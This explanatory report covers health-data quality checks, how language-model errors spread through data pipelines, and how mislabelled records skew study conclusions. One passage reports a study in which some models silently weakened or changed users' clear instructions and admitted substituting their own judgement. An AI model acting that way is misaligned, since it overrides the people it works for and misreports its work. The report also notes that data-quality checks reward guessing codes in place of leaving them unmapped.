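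The range check applies to a test and its unit together, such as calcium in mg/dL. Clair Blacketer, who works on the dashboard, explained on OHDSI's forum that three physicians had helped set the limits to catch biologically implausible values, not abnormal ones. The result of 250 mg/dL is therefore well within bounds. OHDSI removed most of the limits in version 2.0.0 after users complained that they flagged plausible values, so many tests no longer have any. A separate check on units also passes the result because mg/dL suits both codes.

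Thresholds can let an error through even when the rule flags it, especially when a rare test is filed under the code for a common one. Suppose a hospital files 10,000 urine glucose results under the code for blood glucose, along with a million blood results, and every urine value is outside the permitted range for blood. The check finds 10,000 violations among 1,010,000 records, or about 1%. If the threshold is 5%, the default for the sex and unit checks, the check passes. It would fail only if more than about 52,600 urine results were misfiled. The program reports the number of violations, but an analyst with 4,000 check results to review will probably start with the failures.

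### A wrong mapping that a check caught

Sometimes a check does expose an error of meaning. In *Plausible gender checks and ICD-9 > SNOMED mappings*, a thread on OHDSI's forum, a user called esholle reported that the dashboard's plausible-sex check had failed for "Inflammatory disorder of male genital organ". Most of the offending records had the ICD-9 code 616.9 in the source, which means unspecified inflammatory disease of the cervix, vagina and vulva. OMOP's official mapping table had wrongly linked this female code to the male disorder.

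The vocabulary team replied that it would remap three ICD-9 codes to a concept for inflammatory disease of the female genital tract. A few other women in the database had source codes for male conditions, which esholle thought were mistakes in the original data. The same alarm therefore had two causes, and esholle had to look at the source codes to tell them apart.

The plausible-sex check found the wrong mapping because the database stores each patient's sex in a separate field, which contradicted the mapped diagnosis. If the table had linked 616.9 to inflammation of the ovaries, the diagnosis would still have been wrong, but it would have fitted the patient's sex. The check also found the error only because the wrong records made up more than 5% of all records under the male disorder. If the table had linked the code to a diagnosis that was very common in men, the wrong records might have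 stayed below that threshold.

For the urine glucose result, the contradicting field would be the specimen, but OHDSI's list of check types doesn't include one that compares a lab test's code with its specimen.

### What most checks test

*A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* (2017) collected 11,026 checks from six health-data networks and classified all but three. About half (49.6%) tested whether values were plausible without regard to time, for example by flagging heights outside a set range. Another 17.8% tested the format of values, and 13.0% tested for missing values at a single point in time.

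The survey classified only verification checks. According to the full report from Kahn's project, validation checks are much harder to perform, and the networks had supplied too few of them to classify. These comparisons with outside sources, which have the best chance of exposing a wrong meaning, were therefore rare in practice.

The dashboard labels some checks as "validation" even though they use no outside data. One of these counts empty cells in required fields. A high validation score therefore does not mean that anyone compared the records with an independent source.

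Research on data quality has a similar emphasis. An, Lim and Lee (2025), in *Challenges for Data Quality in the Clinical Data Life Cycle*, reviewed 105 papers and found that completeness was the most common measure, appearing in 94 of them. They count "correctness" and "conformance" among its synonyms, so the figure probably overstates the interest in missing data alone. They also conclude that the field still has no gold standard for assessing data quality.

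### What a 98% pass rate means

*Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* (Bhattacharjee, Mugotitsa and colleagues, 2026) describes converting 14 studies from Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda and South Africa to the OMOP format. Each resulting database passed 98% of the dashboard's checks, and the researchers present this as confirmation that the data are robust and reliable.

Each of the 14 databases passed 2,275 of 2,310 checks, with the same number of failures in each category, although the smallest database covered 188 people and the largest 37,749. The researchers attribute this to uniform rules and a consistent conversion process. They may be right, but that would mean the score was unaffected by any difference between a study of postpartum depression in Kenya and one of adults living alone in South Africa. The score probably reflects the layout of the tables and the shared conversion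 program more than the patients' answers. If the program had recorded anxiety scores as depression scores in all 14 databases, the pass rate might well have been the same.

Some checks also passed because of the team's own choices. Of the 255 concepts in the data, 28 were local ones that standard terminologies lacked. The researchers added these to the vocabulary table and marked them as standard so that OHDSI's analysis software could use them. They documented this reasonable decision, but the check for valid standard concepts consults the same table, so it could hardly reject them. The team also used version 2.6.3 of the dashboard, released before OHDSI fixed that check.

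A high pass rate is good evidence that the tables have the right structure and that impossible dates are rare. It also makes it likely that standard software will run on the data without dropping many records. But it is not the percentage of correct records, because each check counts once whether it covers ten rows or ten million. It also doesn't measure how many records have kept their meaning.

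A database can pass almost every conformance check even when most of its distinct condition codes have no mapping. *ETL: From the German Health Data Lab data formats to the OMOP Common Data Model* describes a test database that passed 925 of 926 conformance checks under verification, although only 18.3% of those codes had a mapping, partly because the example data contained some fictional codes. OMOP uses zero to mean "no mapping", and the check for valid standard concepts ignores zeros, so unmapped codes don't cause it to fail. The completeness checks do count zeros, and 80.6% of those checks passed.

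Completeness checks create a bad incentive for teams that map codes with language models. The database's completeness falls when a model returns zero because it cannot find a suitable code, and rises when the model guesses a valid code, even a wrong one. A team could therefore raise its pass rate by replacing every zero with a guess, even if most of the guesses were wrong.

Teams also tend to repair a database until it passes. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* reports that participating organisations ran the dashboard a median of three times. They generally fixed conformance problems first and mapping problems later, and they adjusted the thresholds to suit their data. *Evaluating the impact of OMOP-CDM on data quality insight generation* describes tracing each failed check to its cause, correcting the conversion and running the checks again.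 This is good practice and must remove many of the errors that the checks can detect, but the final pass rate gives little information about errors that they can't.

Philofsky (2023) recommends setting thresholds just above the current failure rates, which makes a new problem easier to notice. But any errors already in the data become part of the baseline.

In the data-quality chapter of *The Book of OHDSI*, Schuemie, Huser and Blacketer cite six studies from 2013 to 2018 as showing that a properly executed conversion of data to OMOP introduces little or no error. Those studies predate today's language models, so they offer limited reassurance about mappings made by these models.

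### Comparing data over time and between sites

Distribution monitoring compares how often codes appear in different periods or places. It can reveal errors that nobody wrote a rule for, as long as they make one period or place differ from another.

Schuemie and colleagues give an example in which the number of records for "Depressive disorder" rose gradually, then fell sharply when the data switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. One common ICD-10 code, F32.9 (major depression, single episode, unspecified), should have mapped to the same concept but did not. An analyst looking at one patient's record would have had little reason to suspect a problem, but it was obvious in a graph of record counts over time.

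A sudden change does not always mean an error. In another of their examples, a diabetes code became much more common when a country changed its reimbursement rules. Doctors were coding differently, and diabetes itself had probably not become more common.

PEDSnet, a children's health research network, monitors changes between successive data deliveries, plots unmapped concepts by year, and compares sites. This monitoring works best when an error begins or ends during the period covered.

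Suppose a hospital receives a million blood glucose results and 10,000 urine glucose results every year. If a new version of a model starts filing urine results under the blood code, the blood count rises by only 1%, which ordinary variation could hide. The urine count falls to zero, which is easy to detect if anyone monitors rare codes. But if the model has made the mistake since the first day, the urine code has never appeared and the blood count has always been 1% too high, so there is no earlier, correct period to compare with. The same is true when a team converts a whole archive with one program, because every year has the same wrong mapping.

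Comparing a hospital's data with data from other hospitals may reveal a constant error. If similar hospitals each have thousands of urine glucose results and this one has none, someone should investigate. Such differences can also be legitimate. Blacketer (2020) compared dashboard results across databases and found that some varied by region. Comparison also can't reveal a mistake that every site makes. The wrong mapping for 616.9 was in a shared table, so any database that relied on that table would have had the same error. Hospitals that use the same language model may also share its mistakes.

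### Why the source matters

Suppose one patient has a blood glucose of 250 mg/dL with the correct code, and another has a urine glucose of 250 mg/dL that a pipeline has coded as blood. The two results now have the same code, unit and value. Any check that uses only those three fields must pass both or reject both, whatever limits it uses. A check needs more information to tell them apart, and the most direct place to find it is the source record.

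People who assess administrative data often have no independent record to check it against. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors*, a study of juvenile justice data, notes that such records are typically the only documentation of their contents, so its researchers judged the data by comparing it with other data in the same system. A team that has just transformed a record usually still has the original to compare it with.

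Automatic rules would catch more errors, including some wrong specimens, if they checked more fields. A rule could flag a "blood" glucose result that arrived in the same order as urine protein and urine pH. Another could flag a very high glucose in a patient with no diabetes diagnosis or treatment. But people have to think of each rule and keep it up to date. According to its change log, OHDSI added to or corrected its lists of acceptable units in five releases between versions 2.6.2 and 2.8.7 because the lists had left out legitimate units.

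The rule about untreated patients would also raise false alarms by flagging people with newly discovered diabetes, whose results are correct and medically important. Blacketer warned of alarm fatigue when explaining why the dashboard has no intermediate warning level. She argued that alerts become easier to ignore as a system adds more alert levels.

Linking the records to outside data can expose errors that internal rules miss. For example, a diabetes registry might have no entry for a patient labeled diabetic in the converted data. *Frameworks, Dimensions, Definitions of Aspects, and Assessment Methods* lists linkage among the established ways to assess health data. Linkage requires permission to use the other data and a reliable way to match patients, and it covers only facts that both sources contain. When the sources disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong. Kahn's project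 saw comparisons with external data, such as census figures, as desirable but left them out of its reporting recommendations, which were a compromise with practical limits.

A reference dictionary tests meaning more directly. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data* listed the expected OMOP concept for each variable and measured how often the conversion assigned exactly that concept. A valid but wrong code counts as a disagreement, so this method can catch errors that the dashboard passes. However, experts must decide the right answers in advance, so the method suits a fixed set of variables better than free text, which may contain phrases nobody anticipated.

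OHDSI also has a tool that searches the descriptions of source codes for a word and reports which matching codes do not lead to the expected concept. In Schuemie and colleagues' example, a search for "gangrene" found the ICD-10 code for "Gangrene and necrosis of lung". That code mapped only to "Pulmonary necrosis", which OMOP did not class as a gangrenous disorder, so a study of gangrene would have missed patients with that code. An analyst has to choose the search words and review the results. Schuemie and colleagues recommend reviewing the mappings most relevant to a study, because checking every mapping by hand is impossible.

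## What happens to errors as records pass through several steps?

The effect of an error that passes the checks depends on what later steps do with it. They may copy it into thousands of records, calculate new values from it, or never use it. A language model that rewrites the same document repeatedly can also add new errors each time.

### Three ways an error spreads

One wrong line in a mapping table affects every record that matches it. Suppose a table has 300 lines, and one wrong line covers 5% of a hospital's million lab results. Then 99.7% of the lines are correct, but 50,000 results get the wrong code. The line in OMOP's official mapping table that gave women a male disorder was an error of this kind. Every affected record has the same original code, so a team can repair them all by correcting the line and rerunning the conversion.

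A single decision by a model can have the same effect. In *EcoTable*, a language model judges whether columns in two tables refer to the same thing, and the system reuses each approved match for every question that needs it. In its example data, the columns "change_type" and "type_hint" look alike, but the first is a category of revision and the second marks a stage of work. If the model matched them, every answer that relied on the match could be wrong.

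A wrong value can also become the input to a later step. Suppose a pipeline files 10,000 urine glucose results as blood glucose, and 600 of them are 200 mg/dL or higher. A rule that flags possible diabetes at that level will flag those 600 on the wrong grounds. The other 9,400 wrong codes don't affect this rule, but a program that calculates the hospital's average blood glucose will use all 10,000. If each flag triggers a letter and a referral, the 600 flags produce 1,200 more mistakes, none of which contains a wrong lab code.

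Repeated rewriting differs from both because each pass can introduce new errors. Suppose a model rewrites a list of 1,000 entries 20 times and alters a random 1% of them each time. About 818 entries will still be right at the end (1,000 × 0.99²⁰). The errors don't share a source code or table line, so no single correction can repair them all.

### Measuring damage without an answer key

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests repeated rewriting on a large scale. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

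Grading an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with. The researchers avoided needing one by pairing each edit with an instruction to undo it. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any change in its content is damage. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model has no memory of earlier ones. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

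The researchers also wrote a program for each domain that extracts a document's content and scores how much of it matches the original. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing the 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

All 19 models in the test damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, they had lost half the content on average, and the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about a quarter. Python code was the only domain in which most models kept at least 98% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of the 52 domains.

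Most of the damage came in sudden, large drops. Round trips in which a document lost at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss, while other round trips left the document almost intact. A reviewer who checked one or two edits could easily miss the bad ones.

Better models also made errors that are harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70 to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22 to 27% of the damage done by the two Claude models. The rest was content that was present but wrong. A simple count can detect a missing entry because the document gets shorter, but it can't detect an altered one.

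Longer documents fared worse. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 60% of documents ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Four OpenAI models did worse in this test, by about six percentage points on average, when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. One likely reason is that the models still wrote out many files by hand instead of changing them with code. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same team, cautions that this set-up does not represent production systems, which can have specialised tools and verification steps.

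GPT-5.4 was also a poor judge of the damage. Laban and colleagues had it rate how well 9,851 returned documents matched the originals. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the domain programs' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among documents close to their original length, the correlation fell to 0.47, which explains about 22% of the variation in the scores. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals. The domain programs can miss some damage too, but they detect a changed quantity or date more reliably than a judge relying on a general impression.

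### Does the loss compound?

If a model kept the same share *r* of a document on every round trip of rewriting, it would keep *r*ⁿ after *n* round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip, so this formula predicts 0.968¹⁰, or 72%, after ten. The model actually kept 80.9%. The table compares the formula with the results for six of the models.

| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Observed after 20 |
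| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | Under 0.1% | 14.7% |

The other 13 models also kept more than the formula predicts. Gemini stayed close to the prediction for six round trips, after which it scored 84% against a predicted 82%. Over the last four round trips it lost only three points, although the formula predicts ten.

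Repetition probably explains much of this. Most environments have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 kept 87% of its documents after repeating one edit ten times, but 67% when the edits varied. Gemini's sudden failures also became less common in later round trips, which fits this explanation. Among its runs that had not yet lost ten points or more at once, about 6% did so on each of the first six round trips, compared with about 2% on each of the last four.

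However, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 began to do better than the formula predicted well before the sixth round trip, so something else must contribute. Some documents may be easier to damage than others. Suppose a quarter of the documents keep 87.2% of their content on each round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's, but after ten it is 81%, because three-quarters of the documents are still intact. The formula fails even though each document's rate of loss is constant. Sudden losses alone would not make the formula fail if every document had the same risk on every round trip.

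The damage continues despite the slower decline. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% after 100. Similar early scores can also diverge later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten. The formula may be more accurate for a pipeline in which every step is a new kind of transformation than it was here, but a team would need to test the whole chain to find out.

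### How far this applies to record pipelines

A round trip can miss a silent semantic error completely. Suppose a model gives "glucose, urine" the blood code 2345-7. When told to reverse the change, it restores "glucose, urine" because the word "urine" still appears in another column. The final document matches the original and scores 100%, but anyone who used the coded version would have had the wrong specimen. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a bad edit can score well if it is easy to undo.

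Coding also often discards detail, which makes it irreversible. For example, a program cannot recover "Bitten by goose" from "Peck by bird". The benchmark excludes such edits unless the model can store the lost detail in a separate file, so its scores measure how well models preserve content, not how well they choose codes.

In other ways, DELEGATE-52 is harsher than a typical pipeline. Many pipelines transform each record a few times, not 20, and can check the output between steps. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that checks and specialised software can reduce the damage in deployed systems, but its note gives no figures for the reduction.

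The models scored are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's results rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so current models may do considerably better. But they still make changes without mentioning them. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business writing tasks with clear and lawful instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. This measure differs from DELEGATE-52's because the models were drafting new text, not preserving an existing document. Many of the changes seem to have been deliberate. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model's reply acknowledged in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

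Narrow instructions don't reliably prevent changes in meaning either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

### When a later step relies on a wrong value

DELEGATE-52 measures damage to a document, but in many pipelines what a later step does with one wrong value matters more. Zhang and colleagues designed RITE, their e-commerce test, to measure this. Using inputs from real logs, they recorded correct runs of nine workflows running on a company's internal platform, for tasks such as recommending products and summarising live sales broadcasts. In each run, they picked values that later steps depended on, 167 in all, and replaced each with a plausible wrong one, such as a neighbouring category or a number in the next range.

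Ten language models then continued the task from the point of the error, with the same tools. For comparison, each model also continued from there with the correct value, and again with an obvious failure such as an error message.

With the correct value, the models' final answers failed in 17 to 28% of runs, depending on the model. The failure rate rose to 44 to 49% with an obvious failure and 60 to 72% with the plausible wrong value. The models detected the wrong value and tried to address it in only 21 to 34% of runs.

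The absolute failure rates are probably overestimates because another language model, GLM-5, marked the answers and was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 runs from all three conditions, it accepted 69 answers, while a majority of human reviewers accepted 89. The differences between the conditions are more reliable because GLM-5 marked all three.

One worked case shows how a model builds on a wrong value. Zhang and colleagues took an article that a user had read and changed its category from finance and stocks to pets and cats. The model, GLM-5.2, treated this as evidence of an interest in pets. It then looked at the user's short videos, which were about comedy and daily life, and counted the absence of finance videos as confirmation. Finally, it recommended cat food and litter boxes to a user who was interested in stocks.

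Some wrong values do no harm. In one case, the average watch time was given as 64 seconds instead of 77, but both values passed the 60-second threshold, so the result was the same. However, a model classified 146 of the 167 wrong values (87%) as ones that would change the task's outcome if an agent relied on them.

Categories that were too broad or too narrow did the most damage. They cut the models' success rate to 18% of what it was with the correct value, and the models noticed only 10% of these errors. The figures come from just 17 of the 167 values, but they are a concern for medical coding, where this kind of mistake is common.

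Early errors in a workflow were easier to notice than late ones but led to fewer correct answers (31% versus 40%), perhaps because more steps depended on them. This difference is uncertain because there were only 13 late errors.

In RITE, a model could recover from a wrong value by calling the original tool again, because the tool did not repeat the error. Among runs in which the model noticed a problem, 66% succeeded when it called the tool again and 39% when it did not. A real pipeline may not allow this kind of recovery. If a mapping table has a wrong line, for example, looking up the term again returns the same wrong code.

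The test also left out values that were once correct but are now out of date, because a model would need other evidence to recognise them. Such values are a risk wherever one step passes notes to another. In an experiment in *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), agents received an outdated conclusion without the current one. Every model relied on the outdated conclusion, including those that ignored it when given both, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that outdated values lowered scores more than any other kind of corrupted memory in all six models. However, those scores came from an automatic proxy that the researchers had not validated as a measure of correct meaning.

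### Why the cause is hard to find later

Someone who finds a wrong value at the end of a pipeline needs to know where it came from and which steps changed it (its provenance). If each step overwrites the record and keeps no log, that history is lost. Even in DELEGATE-52, readers cannot tell from a low score whether the original edit or the attempt to undo it caused the damage.

An early error may also have nothing to do with the wrong final answer. In another of RITE's worked cases, Qwen3.6-35B received shifted start and end times for a broadcast. It called the tool again, got the correct times and used them to fetch the viewers' comments. Later, it set the length of the broadcast's opening at ten minutes on its own, and so chose the wrong comment as the last one. An investigator who saw only the shifted times and the wrong answer would probably blame the times. Zhang and colleagues could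 find the real cause because they had a record of every step.

Rerunning the pipeline may not reproduce an error, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, as ChatGPT did when Ozonze and colleagues repeated their field-matching test. The software may also have changed since the original run. Zhang and colleagues list changes in data, tools and versions as sources of silent errors. A later change can also remove a fault but leave the errors it caused in the database.

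A team that doesn't know what caused an error can't tell how many other records are wrong. A bad line in a mapping table and a single misread note can produce the same wrong record, so the team needs the source value or a log to identify the cause.

A team that finds the cause of an error must also correct everything derived from the wrong value. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether language models can do this in scientific manuscripts. When one fact changed, even the best system failed to update about 30% of the hardest dependent claims, which express a consequence of the fact without repeating it. Similarly, correcting the code on a urine glucose result in a medical record from 2345-7 to 2350-7 does not remove a diabetes flag unless the rule that set it runs again, and rerunning the rule won't change a referral letter that already mentions "possible diabetes".

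## How far do wrong records change conclusions and decisions?

A small share of wrong records can overturn one conclusion, while a much larger share can leave another unchanged. Part of the difference comes from how rare the condition is. The rest depends mainly on whether errors are more common in some groups than in others, and on what people do with the result.

### Rare conditions

Suppose a model reads the notes of 100,000 patients to flag those with a certain condition. The condition's prevalence is 2%, so 2,000 of the patients have it. The model's sensitivity, or recall, is 90%. Its specificity is 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of patients without the condition unflagged.

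The model flags 1,800 of the 2,000 and misses 200. It also flags 1% of the other 98,000, which is 980 people. Its accuracy is 98.8%, because it is right about 98,820 of the 100,000 patients. But 980 of the 2,780 patients it flags, or 35%, do not have the condition. For prevalence *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the formula is:

wrong share of flags = (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*) ÷ [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)]

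The table keeps the same model and changes only the prevalence.

| True prevalence | Accuracy | Wrong share of flags | Prevalence according to the flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 97.2% | 4% | 18.8% |
| 2% | 98.8% | 35% | 2.8% |
| 0.2% | 99.0% | 85% | 1.2% |

Accuracy rises as the flags become less reliable, because most patients are healthy and the model is right about nearly all of them. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a program that flagged nobody would be 99.8% accurate, which is higher than the model's accuracy.

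Raising sensitivity does little to reduce the share of flags that are wrong, while raising specificity reduces it a lot. At 2% prevalence, 33% of the flags would still be wrong with a sensitivity of 100%, but only 5% would be wrong with a specificity of 99.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that the false positive rate accounts for most of the error in measuring rare categories of harmful posts online.

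A total can also be right while many of the records behind it are wrong. At a prevalence of about 9%, this model misses as many true cases as it falsely flags, so the number of flags equals the number of true cases, but one flag in ten is still wrong. A health department that needs only the total could use these data safely, but a clinic that writes to every flagged patient would alarm many healthy people.

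### Random and selective errors

Many studies compare groups instead of counting them. Suppose patients with the 2% condition spend an average of 10 days in hospital, everyone else averages 4, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to length of stay. Because 35% of the flagged patients don't have the condition, the flagged group's average falls to 7.9 days. The unflagged group contains only 200 missed cases among 97,220 people, so its average stays at 4.0. The measured difference is 3.9 days instead of 6, about a third too small. Adding more records won't fix this, because the new flags will be wrong just as often.

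Now suppose the errors depend on length of stay. Long stays produce long notes, which give a model more text to misread, so perhaps the 980 false-positive patients stayed 12 days on average. The measured difference would then be 6.8 days, which is too large. If they stayed only 2 days on average, the measured difference would be 3.1 days, although accuracy is 98.8% in every case.

Selective errors can create a difference where none exists. If two hospitals both have a true prevalence of 2%, but the model's specificity is 99% on one hospital's notes and 98% on the other's, the flagged rates will be 2.8% and 3.8%. Errors that average zero can also distort a comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows this algebraically for a model that scores one group slightly too high and another slightly too low. If each error is half a point, the gap between the groups is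 wrong by a full point.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new drug causes a side effect, with 10,000 patients and three imaginary labellers. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
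| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gave the closest estimate. The second would make the drug look much safer than it is.

Real data can behave in the same way. When a model labelled job postings on LinkedIn, it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the pay gap for remote work came out nearly 40% too small, as Farahat (2026) found in *Who Is the Regression About?*

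Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of literacy lessons in 30 American schools, the effect was 0.44 with human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not produce the closest estimate. The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowdworkers and may contain mistakes, so this case is better evidence that results depend on the choice of model than that any particular model was wrong.

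### A test with 2,361 hypotheses

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. Its 37 labelling tasks, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, came from 21 published social science data sets. Eighteen models each labelled the texts using five to seven versions of the instructions per task, producing 13 million labels in total.

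The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it disagreed with the conclusion from human labels on whether the difference was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance, by the usual 5% standard) or on its direction.

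In their main result, the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. This figure gives equal weight to two error rates. For GPT-4o, 26.3% of conclusions were wrong where the human labels showed no difference, and 36.0% were wrong where they showed one. The average, 31.2%, is the risk a researcher would face if half of the hypotheses they tested were true.

| Labels from | False alarms | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
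| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Random labels hide nearly every real difference but seldom create a false one. The models' labels created false differences about three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that many of the models' errors affected some kinds of records more than others. For several models and tasks, the models' labels also led to worse conclusions than randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy score.

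Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average. It was within 10% of the size found with human labels in only 2.7% of these cases.

The risk varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and similar judgements. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with false alarm rates approaching 70%. This is partly due to the scoring, since a tiny change in the data can move a borderline result across the threshold. But error rates were still substantial for results far from it.

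Better labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. One task had an accuracy score of 93% and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Detailed instructions made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy, and agreement among human labellers did not predict the risk. Together, the predictors explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher could not use them to tell which conclusions were wrong.

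The variation between models also makes deliberate abuse easy. By choosing which model and instructions to use, someone could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences.

Human labels helped most. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false alarms fell to around 10%, compared with 30 to 38% with uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%. Baumann and colleagues also tried two statistical methods that use human labels to correct a result based on model labels. These reduced false alarms, in one case to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

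The advantage of using human labels alone may not hold for large databases. No task in the study used more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 labels covered at least a tenth of each data set. A hospital database with millions of records can reveal much smaller differences, which a sample of 1,000 would usually miss.

The models in the study are all at least a year and a half older than the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Qwen3, the newest family tested, came out in April 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear whether their remaining mistakes are less selective, and nobody appears to have rerun the study with them. Within the study, larger models brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters cut the risk for Llama 3.1 only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

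Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual margins of error ignore variation from the choice of model or instructions. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than they should have been. The problem gets worse as data sets grow, because labelling more items shrinks the stated margin of error but not this variation. A hospital that coded ten million records with one model could therefore report a very precise figure that a second model would contradict.

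### When errors matter little

Some errors do not change the conclusion. According to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, Hripcsak and co-authors found that translating diagnoses from ICD-9 billing codes to SNOMED CT generally made little difference to which patients a study selects.

Some coding errors don't change which patients a study selects, because studies usually define a condition by a group of codes. If a mapping turns diabetes with kidney disease into plain diabetes, the patient still enters a study of diabetes, though not a study of diabetic kidney disease. Repeated records also help, because one correct record is enough to select the patient. Suppose a diabetic patient has five diabetes records and a model miscodes each with a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, the chance that it miscodes all five is 1 in 100,000.

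Having more records per patient makes false positives more likely when a rule accepts any single code. If patients without diabetes each have 50 records, and each record has a 0.1% chance of wrongly receiving a diabetes code, about 5% of these patients would get at least one, and the rule would select them all. A language model's errors may not be independent, however, since it can misread the same phrase in the same way each time.

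Other evidence on cohorts is less reassuring. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tried to replace the list of older British codes for each of 276 diseases with one SNOMED CT concept and everything beneath it, which was possible for 257. The new definition selected exactly the same patients as the old list for only 29 of those 257 diseases, and the match scored above 0.9 (where 1 is perfect) for 135, or 52.5%. Many of the differences reflect where a disease's boundary lies rather than wrong codes. For example, "other hemolytic anemia" depends on what it excludes, which a single concept cannot express. Both studies concern fixed mappings between terminologies, not models that read each note separately.

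In *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict dementia from doctors' notes. Another language model first extracted the results of memory and thinking tests from the notes. The prediction model practised forecasting those results, then trained on the diagnosis itself, which was based on dementia specialists' ratings. Experts checked the extraction on 600 notes and found 98.17% of the values correct. The researchers report that the predictions held up even with a much higher rate of extraction errors.

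The design limits the harm wrong values can do. They affect only the practice stage, where a forecast counted as correct if it was within two points on the main 30-point test, so small errors often made no difference. A version of the model that skipped this stage still scored 79.9% on a standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, compared with 84.0% for the full version. The researchers also compared the predictions with the specialists' diagnoses, so serious damage would have shown up.

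Tests of this kind usually add errors at random, and random errors tend to average out in training. If the extraction had failed mainly for patients who later developed dementia, the result could have been different. A hospital that used the extracted scores directly, for instance to decide who gets a drug, would have no later stage to reduce the effect of the errors.

### The dispute over hospital coding

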